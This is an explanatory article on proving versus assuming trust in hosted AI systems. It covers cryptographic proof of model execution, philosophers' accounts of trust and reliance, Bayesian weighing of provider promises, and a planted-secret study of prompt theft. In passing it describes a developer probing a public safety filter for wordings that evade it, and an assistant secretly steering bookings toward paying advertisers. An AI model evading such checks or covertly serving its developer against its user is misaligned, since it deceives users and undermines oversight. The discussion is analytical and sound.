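# Trust in AI systems: proving what a system does and assuming it

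## What there is to prove about an AI system

Trust in an AI system is confidence that the system will do what someone relies on it to do. Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, reach it over the internet. The model runs on a company's computers, which users cannot inspect. The company is their main source of information about which model they are using, what happens to their questions and how often the answers are wrong. Researchers in cryptography, computer security and AI policy are trying to replace some of what companies say with evidence that outsiders can check. Their progress depends a good deal on what the evidence is meant to show.

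A *model* is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nearly everything that distinguishes it from other models of the same design is in its *weights*, a list of numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that are adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Two models with the same design but different weights can behave quite differently. *Inference* means running a trained model on an input. A language model does this by repeatedly computing which fragment of text, or token, should come next. The *provider* is the company that runs the model to answer users' requests, which may not be the company that trained it.

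Two tools from cryptography come up often. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone who applies the same public recipe to the same file gets the same fingerprint, and a change to any part of the file gives a different one, so a hash of 64 characters is enough to check a file of many gigabytes. A *digital signature* is a number that a signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested both on signed records of an AI agent's answers. When they altered one random byte of a record, the signature check failed in all 100 trials. When they altered the answer, its hash failed to match the record, again in all 100 trials. A signed statement can still be false, since a signer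 can lie.

### A clinic and three promises

Suppose a clinic subscribes to a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's machines, for help with drug doses. Its doctors type in a patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines and ask for a dose. The provider promises that the model is M, which the clinic's pharmacist has tried and liked. It also promises that it keeps no patient data and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain a dangerous dosing error. Theclinic, the provider and M are invented, but most of the ways the promises could fail are real.

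The computer scientist Butler Lampson writes in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* that "a trusted system must be trusted for something". If the provider tells the clinic that it can trust the system, the provider is making at least four claims at once, about identity, execution, data handling and behaviour.

### Identity and execution

*Identity* is the claim that the provider has installed these weights and this code. A hash is the natural way to state it, but a hash of the weights alone does not quite identify a model, because changing other parts of the system may also change its answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proving that inference was correct, identifies a model by its rounded weights, the scaling factors for its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), its structure, how it splits text into tokens, its conventions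 for context and position, and its rule for choosing the next token.

A product name identifies a system much less precisely. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek arranged for every request to its model V4 Pro to go to a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, from 14 September 2026. A customer who had tested V4 Pro would get Flash under the old name without changing any code. DeepSeek charges less for Flash and reports that it does better on the company's own tests. Flash may well be better, but the customer's tests were of V4 Pro.

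*Execution* is the claim that this particular answer came from those weights and that code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls the task of confirming this claim "inference verification". A provider can keep M on its disks, with the right hash, but save money by using a cheaper model to answer the clinic. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that if the provider makes such substitutions rarely enough, nobody can detect them from the text of the answers alone.

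*FlashProve-Next* instead sets out to prove a statement with several conditions. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to one configuration of the model, including the weights and any hidden instructions, while keeping the configuration itself secret. The provider must then hold a record of a computation that fits this configuration and generated this answer to this request. The share of the computation that falls outside rounding tolerance and the share of tokens that break the rule for choosing them must both stay below public limits. Even then, the provider might have produced the record afterwards. The paper argues that the provider would gain nothing by doing so, because it costs at least as much as honest inference. *Seal, Then Sample* has a similar reservation about its own method, in which the provider proves a repeat of the computation, because this is no evidence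 that the original run took place.

Substituting one model for another is not always fraud. When the safety checks on some of Anthropic's Claude models block a request, the company reruns it on a less capable model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, published by Anthropic, promises the user a notice and a label naming the model that answered. When the checks on Claude Fable 5 block a request in biology, chemistry or the life sciences, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5. The checks cover files and search results as well as what the user typed, so something in a patient's notes could conceivably get a clinic's request blocked.

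Users also can't always tell which model answered them. In the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of Cursor, a programming tool that passes requests on to Anthropic, asked how to tell when Opus 4.8 had answered in place of Fable 5. Someone replied that the editor kept displaying Fable 5 and that only the usage records showed the switch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes professional evaluators who could not readily tell which model they were getting, and gives a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. A score from such a run is evidence about the model that answered, which may not be the model named in the results.

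### Data handling and behaviour

*Data handling* is the claim that the service keeps and shares nothing it should not. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Kimi, of passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. If this is true, execution and data handling failed together, because customers who chose Kimi got another company's model and their files went to that company. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot allegedly sent nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent. One of the customers, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had supplied internal code from several firms and working access credentials. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. The accusation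 should be treated with some caution, since Anthropic competes with Moonshot and does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

A system can also prove execution without providing confidentiality. Jin and colleagues built one that lets the developer of an AI agent prove to a user that a known safety filter ran before an answer went out. It does not hide the question or the answer from the developer, and was not designed to, because the developer typically sits between the user and the agent.

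*Behaviour* is the claim that the model will act acceptably on inputs nobody has tried. The same experiment shows that proof of execution does little to support this claim. One of the filters was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and in the tests it caught 54% of the unsafe items. A user could therefore have a flawless proof that the filter ran on an answer that is still unsafe. A malicious developer can also study the filter, which has to be public for the proof to work, and look for wordings that get past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers for these reasons not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

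Behaviour is the hardest of the four to prove because it includes what the system does with inputs nobody has tried. The provider's weights and code already exist, so someone could hash them today. But the clinic's next patient may have failing kidneys and take a combination of six medicines that no tester typed in.

Any one of the claims can be true while the others are false. The provider may have M installed but send the clinic's questions to a worse model that logs every word. Monday's answer may have come from M even though M got the dose wrong, and the provider kept the patient's notes and removed M on Tuesday. A provider that secretly runs an inferior model may still delete every request immediately. And a provider could replace M with a better model without telling anyone, store everything, and keep the rate of dangerous errors well below 1 in 1,000.

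The claims about execution and behaviour are easier to separate than the evidence for them. If the pharmacist has tested M on dosing questions, the results apply to the clinic's daily answers only if M produces those answers. Proof of execution therefore matters for behaviour because it shows that the clinic is using the model that was tested. It adds nothing to the test results. If M gets one dose in fifty wrong, proof that M is running unaltered shows that the clinic is using a model with that error rate.

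### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

In computer security, a "trusted" component is one whose failure can break the security policy (the rules the system exists to enforce), while a "trustworthy" component is one that won't fail. *What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020) adopts this distinction from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and gives the example of an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on them, but not trustworthy.

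Another remark of Anderson's, which the web page *publications on Computer Security* reproduces, comes closer to the clinic. You don't trust Anderson with your medical records, because Anderson hasn't got them. You trust your doctor, who has, and who is for that reason in a position to harm you. In this sense the clinic's patients trust the provider from the moment a doctor pastes in their notes, whatever they think of the provider and whether or not they have heard of it. (Philosophers generally mean something else by trust.)

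*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a "trustworthy" system as one that warrants trust because someone can validate its behaviour convincingly, for instance by formal analysis or code review. The absence of failure so far is not enough. The usage has never been entirely consistent, though. The glossary describes a "trusted system" as one that operates as expected despite errors and attacks, which also seems to imply that the system deserves trust.

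Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, traces how the distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy" was lost. In the 1980s, trusted components were the ones that could hurt you, and trustworthy ones came with evidence that they would not. Gollmann says of trusted computing bases, the combinations of hardware and software that enforce a system's security policy, that they "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". Later the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, defined "roots of trust" as components that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehavior. This matches the old meaning of "trusted", but the definition also treats those components as the means of describing how trustworthy the whole machine is, and Gollmann argues that this removes the distinction.

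The same caution applies to the trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. It can produce an attestation, a signed report of which software the machine has loaded. Jin and colleagues ran their filter in Amazon's trusted execution environment. Their proofs hold if Amazon's system records the code correctly and protects the signing keys. A user who accepts the proofs assumes that it does both, which makes Amazon a trusted party in Anderson's sense.

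### Verifiable claims

In AI policy, the practice of asking for evidence claim by claim owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020). The report had 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes, and grew out of a workshop the year before. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published statements of principle, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether any of them acted accordingly. Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood evidence and arguments can affect, a looser standard than mathematical proof. They compared this to air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, laws and institutions that support flying, rather than the maker's publicity about safety. Their ten recommendations included outside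 audits, the sharing of incidents and security features in AI chips. They also conceded that verification would not be enough by itself, since some important claims cannot be verified.

The report lists typical claims by AI developers, including that they will act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to say what would refute that one. The clinic's promises are much easier to test, at least once the clinic and the provider have agreed on which dosing errors count as dangerous. The clinic could specify the evidence it requires in its contract. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) suggests that American government agencies do this by requiring a supplier to state which constraints it checked, by what method and within what margin of uncertainty.

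Evidence for the promise that the model is M would be a fresh signed record, or a cryptographic proof, that ties each answer to M's published hash. The record must be fresh because a genuine record can be too old to be useful, as in Anderson's example of an unaltered cheque that is seven months old where cheques lapse after six. Evidence for the promise about patient data would be an inspection of every program and company that handles a request, together with proof that the inspected programs are the ones in use. Evidence for the dosing promise would be a test by someone other than the provider, on several thousand questions like those the clinic's doctors ask, with pharmacists counting the dangerous errors.

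## What trust is, and whether people's trust in AI follows the evidence

A clinic with all of this evidence could use the model with some confidence. Whether it would then trust the model, or the provider, depends on what trust is. Philosophers have argued about that since the 1980s, mostly in the context of trust between people.

### Reliance and the extra factor

To rely on something is to plan assuming that it will happen. People rely on alarm clocks and buses as well as on each other, and they can do so even when they have doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers think that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's words, but they disagree about what that factor is.

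Annette Baier, whose 1986 article started much of the debate, separated trust from reliance by how people react to failure. People are disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but they can feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Baier's best-known example, which Viehoff (2023) discusses in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, is the people of Königsberg, who supposedly planned part of their day around Immanuel Kant's regular walk. They relied on Kant but did not trust him to walk. He had promised them nothing, so staying home one day might have made them late but would not have wronged them.

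Baier proposed goodwill as the extra factor, so that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill. But a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, and people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them. In 1996, Karen Jones added the condition that the trusted person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Jones later dropped goodwill altogether, because it leaves out too many cases of trust if it means friendly feeling and explains very little if it means any decent motive.

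Russell Hardin proposed self-interest instead. On his account, you can trust people who want to keep their relationship with you and therefore treat your interests as part of their own. This describes the clinic's provider fairly well, since it wants the clinic to renew its subscription. But the motive protects only those interests whose neglect the clinic would notice. The encyclopedia makes the same objection with an employer who treats women on his staff well because he likes to daydream about them. He wants them to stay, so he looks after their interests where they can see it, but they probably wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew why. A provider that kept patients' notes without telling the clinic could also satisfy Hardin's condition.

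A third group of philosophers, including Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, focuses on how people respond to being trusted. If I trust you, I expect you to treat my reliance on you as a reason to do what I'm trusting you to do. This explains why a failure feels like a betrayal. But it also requires you to know that I trust you, whereas Baier thought that people constantly trust each other without anyone noticing.

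On Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, whatever their motive. If Hawley's partner came to expect her to cook every night, he would be relying on her but not trusting her, because she had made no commitment to do so. Andrew Kirton gives a counterexample to this account too. A sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers saved the officers first, and the sailor felt betrayed.

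Hawley's account is probably the most useful of these for trust in companies. The clinic can't know whether the provider feels goodwill, or whether a company can feel anything, but it can read in the contract what the provider has promised. It trusts the provider to delete patients' notes because the provider promised to. If the provider has never promised quick answers, the clinic only relies on getting them.

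### Can anyone trust a machine?

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". They applied the word to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that applying it to the technology was a mistake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A trusts B to do something only if A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent, and is vulnerable to what B does. It must also be possible for B to betray A, and A must expect B to act from goodwill or from a commitment to A.
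2. An AI system can meet the conditions about confidence, competence and vulnerability.
3. Only a full moral agent can betray anyone, and an AI system is not one.
4. Goodwill requires feelings, which an AI system does not have.
5. A commitment of the relevant kind requires someone who can bear responsibility for keeping or breaking it, which an AI system cannot do.
6. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

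Ryan supports premise 3 with Herman Tavani's story about a robot driver called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and Johnny-Bot will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down but concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's program left it no choice.

Someone could reject premise 1 and say that trust is only a prediction about what the trusted party will do. An AI system could then easily count as trusted. Ryan replies that such a prediction is only reliance. Being based on past behaviour, it can't go beyond a person's record as trust can, for example when former enemies sign a peace treaty.

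Ryan's argument covers only AI built for limited tasks, so it does not directly address today's general-purpose language models. But greater ability alone affects only competence, which Ryan was already willing to grant. Anyone who rejects the conclusion because of recent progress would have to show that the newer systems have feelings or can bear responsibility.

Ryan also worries that if people talk as though a car's software had broken their trust, its manufacturer may find it easier to avoid responsibility for a crash. He does not object to trusting the people and companies behind a system. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its algorithms and trust the company to deal with fraud.

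*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the replies to arguments like this one. Some philosophers lower the standard for being an agent. Starke and colleagues use the example of the Berlin key, which comes out of the lock only after its owner has locked the door. They count the key as an agent in a weak sense because it helps to enforce a rule about locking up, and they argue that AI systems can be agents in this sense too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such a minimal agent could meet the expectations that come with trust.

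Others keep the same view of the machine but change what distinguishes trust from reliance. C. Thi Nguyen thinks that we trust something when we rely on it with an "unquestioning attitude", as a climber does with a rope. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò say something similar about medical AI, where a physician first checks how well a system performs and begins to trust it when they keep using it without checking. Durán and Pozzi ask why this isn't plain reliance, since people rely on many things they never check.

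Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, has since abandoned the search for an extra factor. On this newer account, trust is a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system, so a physician who gets good results with little monitoring trusts it a great deal. All reliance therefore involves some trust. Ferrario suggests that trust may matter less than reliance in people's dealings with AI.

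Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions that develop and use it. But developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. Philip Nickel takes a middle position, in which a physician gives the system some discretion and expects it to work as it should, while its makers are morally obliged to make sure it does. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear whom or what the physician trusts. That ambiguity seems tolerable, at least for a clinic, which mostly needs to know whom to hold responsible. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, take the related view that trustworthiness belongs to a network that includes people, and never to the artefact alone.

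Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, accept that machines have no motives but keep the word "trust" and give it a separate meaning for AI. They call a system trustworthy if it is reliable and also fair, reasonably transparent and respectful of people's autonomy. Their example is programs that detect skin cancer well in testing but do much worse on dark skin. The example is not entirely convincing, because one could call such a program unreliable for patients with dark skin. Their other concerns, such as who answers for a wrong diagnosis and how far a doctor should defer to the program, go beyond reliability.

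Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about how to use the word "trust". A good concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain cooperation, account for feelings of betrayal and make sense of distrust. Viehoff finds that the narrow concept, which applies only to agents, and the broad one, which also covers machines, do about equally well, provided that everyone uses the same one. Mixing them is risky because people may call a chatbot trustworthy in the broad sense and then respond to it as if it cared about them. Defenders of the narrow concept tend to overlook that it rules out distrust of machines as well as trust, even though distrust of some machines is useful.

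The clinic does not have to wait for philosophers to settle this. Durán and Pozzi note that everyone who thinks trust in AI is possible requires the system to be reliable, and Ryan requires the same of anything we rely on. The clinic can therefore ask whether M is reliable enough to use and, separately, whether the provider will keep its commitments.

### Does checking replace trust?

Several philosophers regard checking as a sign that trust is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, beyond some threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, writes that trust becomes "redundant when action or outcomes are guaranteed". If this is right, a perfect proof that M wrote an answer would remove the clinic's need to trust the provider rather than lead the clinic to trust it.

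It is common sense, however, to look into people before trusting them with anything important. Hardin thought that a rational person estimates how trustworthy someone is and revises the estimate as evidence comes in. The encyclopedia remarks that it would be odd if whatever justified an attitude such as trust also destroyed it.

Testing an AI system need not conflict with trusting it later. Suppose a clinic's pharmacist tries a system on dosing questions for a month, and the doctors then use it without repeating the tests. The tests give the doctors a reason to rely on the system, but they are still trusting its later answers, because nobody has checked those. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò described this sequence for physicians.

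A proof of execution for every answer does cover the later answers. If a valid signed record comes with each one, the clinic no longer has to trust the provider's word that M produced it, although it must still trust whoever made the hardware behind the signature. The proof also makes it safer for the doctors to stop testing M, because a substitution like the one DeepSeek made for V4 Pro would show up in the records.

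No such proof exists for the dose itself. A doctor could work out each dose by hand, but then there would be little point in asking M. So evidence can make it reasonable to rely on M for the next patient's dose, but the doctor still has to rely on it.

It also matters who does the checking. If the clinic's software verifies the signatures automatically, the doctors never need to think about them and can have Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. On Ferrario's newer account, a check that takes almost no effort hardly reduces trust. Even between people, monitoring may not exclude trust. Viehoff cites cases Gordon described in 2022, in which someone seems to trust another person while checking up on them.

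The worry about monitoring comes from friendships and families, where checking up on someone can be an insult, but a clinic can inspect a supplier without insulting anyone. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) reports a philosophical argument that goes further. It holds that when we cannot form beliefs about the motives of the people we deal with, our dealings with them should rest on assurances and guarantees that reduce the need for trust. This applies especially where their interests may conflict with ours, as a provider's may conflict with a clinic's.

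Baier proposed that a trusting relationship is sound if it would survive each party knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. The relationship fails this test if the provider is counting on the clinic never to see its logs, because inspecting them would rightly end the clinic's trust. Baier thought that people often could not run this test without ceasing to trust each other, which is a serious drawback in a marriage but a much smaller one in a software contract.

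### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives an account of when trust in AI is well placed. On this account, a user trusts a system only if they are vulnerable to it, meaning that they see something bad could happen and don't want it to. They must also believe that the system will keep to a "contract", which can be any behaviour people expect of it, such as accuracy or the protection of private data. Jacovi and colleagues insist on making the contract explicit. They also tie it to a context, because a medical model may do well on samples like its training data and badly on unusual ones.

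Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model's correctness means having a way to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. For example, two models might each answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. One guesses at random. The other is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others, and an explanation of how it works reveals which are which. The second model is no more accurate overall, but a user can trust it on the cases it tends to get right. The clinic therefore needs to know more than that its model's error rate is 1 in 1,000. It would help a good deal to know that most of the errors concern patients with failing kidneys.

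Trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), which uses the same definition, adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Suppose a doctor trusts an AI system because its answers sound confident, and the system happens to be very good. The doctor's trust is appropriate, but only by luck. A rough test for such cases is whether the doctor would have trusted the system just as much if it had been bad.

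Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted too. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out the four combinations and concludes that designers should try to prevent unwarranted distrust as well as unwarranted trust. If a clinic refuses to use a good model, its patients lose any help the model would have given them.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways a system's trustworthiness can lead people to trust it. Trust is intrinsic when it comes from seeing how the system reasons, and extrinsic when it comes from seeing how the system behaves. Durán and Pozzi describe a similar division between people who want AI systems to be transparent and "computational reliabilists", who are willing to accept opaque ones. Even with a transparent system, a doctor may learn that a program classified a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical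 and wider than 6 mm, and still not know whether the classification is correct.

Reliabilists look instead at how well a system performs in technical tests, whether its design and data reflect sound science, and whether its results have survived debate among specialists. They count a system as reliable if it gives scientifically valid results more often than not, so it can still qualify after telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. That is hard to accept in medicine. Philosophers still disagree about whether a good record is enough when nobody can explain the system. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's view that it can be against Fan's view that opacity rules out trust. A clinic that uses a hosted model mostly has to rely on the model's record, because it can see the answers but not how the model produces them.

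Manzini and colleagues are more specific about the evidence that users should have. They say that users of AI assistants, which carry out tasks for people, need to consider the developer as well as the assistant. Both should be competent and *aligned* with the user, meaning that they act in line with the user's values and interests. A competent assistant may still not be aligned. In one of their examples, an assistant seems to book holidays to suit its user, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that had paid for this.

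They ask for evidence at three levels. The first is design, where developers should evaluate the assistant throughout development, monitor it after release, and study how people use it and how its manner affects them. The second is the developer's organisational practices, including published principles, internal review bodies, a framework for managing risks, and testing teams independent of the people who build the assistant. The third is governance by outsiders such as regulators, standards bodies and auditors.

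Each level makes up for a weakness in the one before. Good design is not enough because large models can behave in ways their developers did not predict, and because developers end up holding a lot of personal information about users. Good internal practices are not enough because developers have commercial interests and often face few consequences for breaking a voluntary commitment. All six authors worked for Google, which develops such assistants, yet they do not think a developer's own evidence is sufficient.

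Manzini and colleagues cite Brundage and colleagues' idea of verifiable claims, and say that good documentation can largely replace direct trust in a developer. They also say that documentation can never amount to full proof, because assistants act with a good deal of autonomy and some uncertainty will always remain. They leave open how much evaluation is enough, which the clinic would have to decide.

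### What surveys and experiments measure

Whether people do trust AI is a separate question from when they should, and it is usually studied through surveys. Ryan cites two that predate today's chatbots. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 979 technology experts, business leaders and activists about the effects of AI, and 63% expected it to leave people better off. In the other survey, by the investment firm Blumberg Capital, half of 1,000 Americans said they were fearful of AI.

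The first figure is a forecast about society, and the second describes a feeling. Neither is about a particular system, so neither can show whether people trust the systems that deserve it. Someone may fear AI in general and still reasonably use a program that reads X-rays.

Even if a more precise question showed that 80% of the clinic's doctors trusted M to calculate doses, the result would describe the doctors' attitudes, not how well M calculates doses. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever they trust, and either can exist without the other for a long time. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. A survey of her patients would very likely have found that most of them trusted her. A rise in trust from one year to the next would not show that a system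 had improved either, since advertising or habit could have the same effect.

Experiments can do better than surveys because the experimenter can change the system and watch what people do. Results so far give some reason to think that trust often follows things other than reliability. Manzini and colleagues cite studies in which people put more trust in machines that looked or behaved more like humans, and judged more autonomous systems to be more competent. Human-like behaviour may even make up for low reliability in users' eyes. Conversational programs also tend to produce text that is believable even when false. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, have formed emotional bonds with it while knowing that it is a machine.

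In experiments by Malle and Ullman, which Viehoff cites, most participants had no difficulty judging how trustworthy an AI agent was. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary people find talk of an AI's trustworthiness absurd. It does not refute Ryan's view that such talk is a mistake.

Several problems limit how far this research can be relied on. Manzini and colleagues point out that researchers usually work in controlled laboratory settings and study the machine in isolation from the company behind it. Some researchers mainly want to know how to get people to adopt a technology, and assume that more trust is better. Ferrario cites systematic reviews from 2021 and 2024 that found no consistent, methodologically sound body of evidence on how people come to trust AI. Many experiments may also fail to measure trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it, because their definition requires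 the user to be at risk, and a volunteer may lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer.

Measuring reliance is often more informative than asking about trust. Suppose two doctors put the same 100 questions to M, which gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Doctor A accepts all 100 answers. Doctor B accepts 85 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. Both may say in a survey that they trust M, but A shows more over-reliance, which means accepting answers that one should have rejected. B accepted only two such answers, but also showed a little under-reliance by rejecting five right ones.

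An experimenter could test whether the doctors' trust is warranted by secretly replacing M with a worse model behind the same screen. If B starts to reject more answers, B's trust depended on the model's quality. If A still accepts everything, A's trust was unwarranted from the start, even on the 90 questions that M got right. Training A to judge answers as B does would protect some patients, but M would still get ten questions wrong.

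## What a company's own word and documents are worth

Most of what the clinic knows about its provider comes from the provider itself, through a contract, a privacy page, and perhaps a long document about the model. The provider has an interest in being believed. Its promise to keep no patient data is evidence only to the extent that providers who keep no data are more likely to make that promise than providers who do.

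### How far a promise should move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the provider deletes everything divided by the chance that it doesn't, as the clinic judged them before reading the promise. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the clinic has read it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a provider would make the promise if it deletes everything, divided by the probability that it would make the promise if it doesn't.

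Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of honest providers promise to retain nothing, and that 80% of careless ones do too, because customers ask for the promise and it is easy to write. An honest provider is then about 1.2 times as likely as a careless one to make the promise (0.95/0.80). A clinic that thought its provider was 50% likely to be honest should move to about 54% after reading the promise, and one that started at 75% should move to 78%.

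On the same figures, a missing promise is much stronger evidence than a promise. Only 5% of honest providers make no promise, compared with 20% of careless ones, so a missing promise cuts the odds that a provider is honest by a factor of four and lowers the clinic's estimate from 50% to 20%. It makes sense to avoid a provider that won't promise, but a promise is only slightly reassuring.

Repeating a promise adds very little evidence, because a provider that has made it once will nearly always make it again. If the provider makes the promise on its website, in a brochure and on the phone, the clinic shouldn't multiply by 1.2 three times.

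The promise may also cover only one of several companies that see the request. If a request passes through four companies and the clinic is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 81% sure of all four, assuming they fail independently.

### Making a false promise expensive

A promise is better evidence when careless providers are less likely to make it. Suppose the clinic's contract requires the provider to pay $1 million if it keeps any patient's notes. If 90% of honest providers would sign but only 20% of careless ones, an honest provider is 4.5 times as likely to sign. A clinic that was 50% confident the provider was honest should be 82% confident once the provider signs.

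Whether a careless provider signs depends on what it expects to gain and lose. Suppose the contract is worth $50,000 to it and the penalty for a broken promise is $1 million. If customers discover one broken promise in a hundred, the expected penalty is $10,000, and signing is still profitable. If they discover one in ten, the expected penalty is $100,000, which is more than the contract is worth. The expected penalty is the penalty times the chance of discovery, so even a huge penalty has little effect when nobody can discover the broken promise.

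Many software contracts also cap damages at roughly what the customer has paid over the past year. With a cap of $60,000 and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected penalty falls to $6,000. Regulators can raise the penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

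Providers can also lose business by being open about how they handle data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data retention policy. Nvidia reportedly moved sensitive work to its own models. A provider that kept just as much data but published a more reassuring privacy page would presumably have kept the business, at least until someone found out. This is one reason to expect careless providers to make such reassurances freely.

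This assumes that a careless provider knows it is careless. A provider that wrongly believes it deletes everything will sign the million-dollar contract in good faith. Liability can still give the provider a reason to inspect its systems before signing, but it does not screen out honest mistakes the way it does lies.

### Two million planted secrets

In November 2026 the security company Dragos published a large test of such promises by a team under its chief research officer, HD Moore. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) reports that the team planted secrets in two million prompts, the texts that users send to AI models. The team found three breached providers, stolen prompts, and ignored settings for *zero data retention*, a provider's promise not to keep users' requests or the answers.

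KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes a method in which each prompt contained its own web links and access keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. The keys were real, but they opened only empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Each link and key existed only in one prompt, so whoever used it must have got it from that prompt. The team could then look up which model, intermediary and privacy setting the prompt had been sent with.

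The team also traced the routes that requests took. It put the address of an image on Dragos's server into each request, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address and when it did so. Slightly broken requests also exposed the chain of intermediaries, because each intermediary wrapped the next one's error message in its own. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found a system it could not identify on several hundred of them.

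The three breaches were the most serious finding. The earliest began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, the team sent one provider a couple of hundred keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole all of these requests and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

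Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. KBY Technologies points out that, if so, a customer's retention setting could not have protected those requests, because the attacker copied them before the provider applied it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting. This does not prove a broken promise, because an attacker can copy a request in transit even if the provider never stores it, though the clinic's patients would be no better off if that is what happened.

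Data also leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and read the requests they received. One, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. A separate intermediary had been forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers. The intermediary has since told Dragos that it stopped.

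The finding most relevant to retention promises concerns a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name. From July to October, the lab's systems fetched the links in over half of the prompts that the team sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests whose settings ruled out data collection or retention. They also fetched links from prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models.

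Fetching a link does not prove that anyone stored the prompt, since a system might open links while it handles the request. It is much harder to explain that way why someone posted the secret link from one prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have been reading a stored copy.

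### What the companies said

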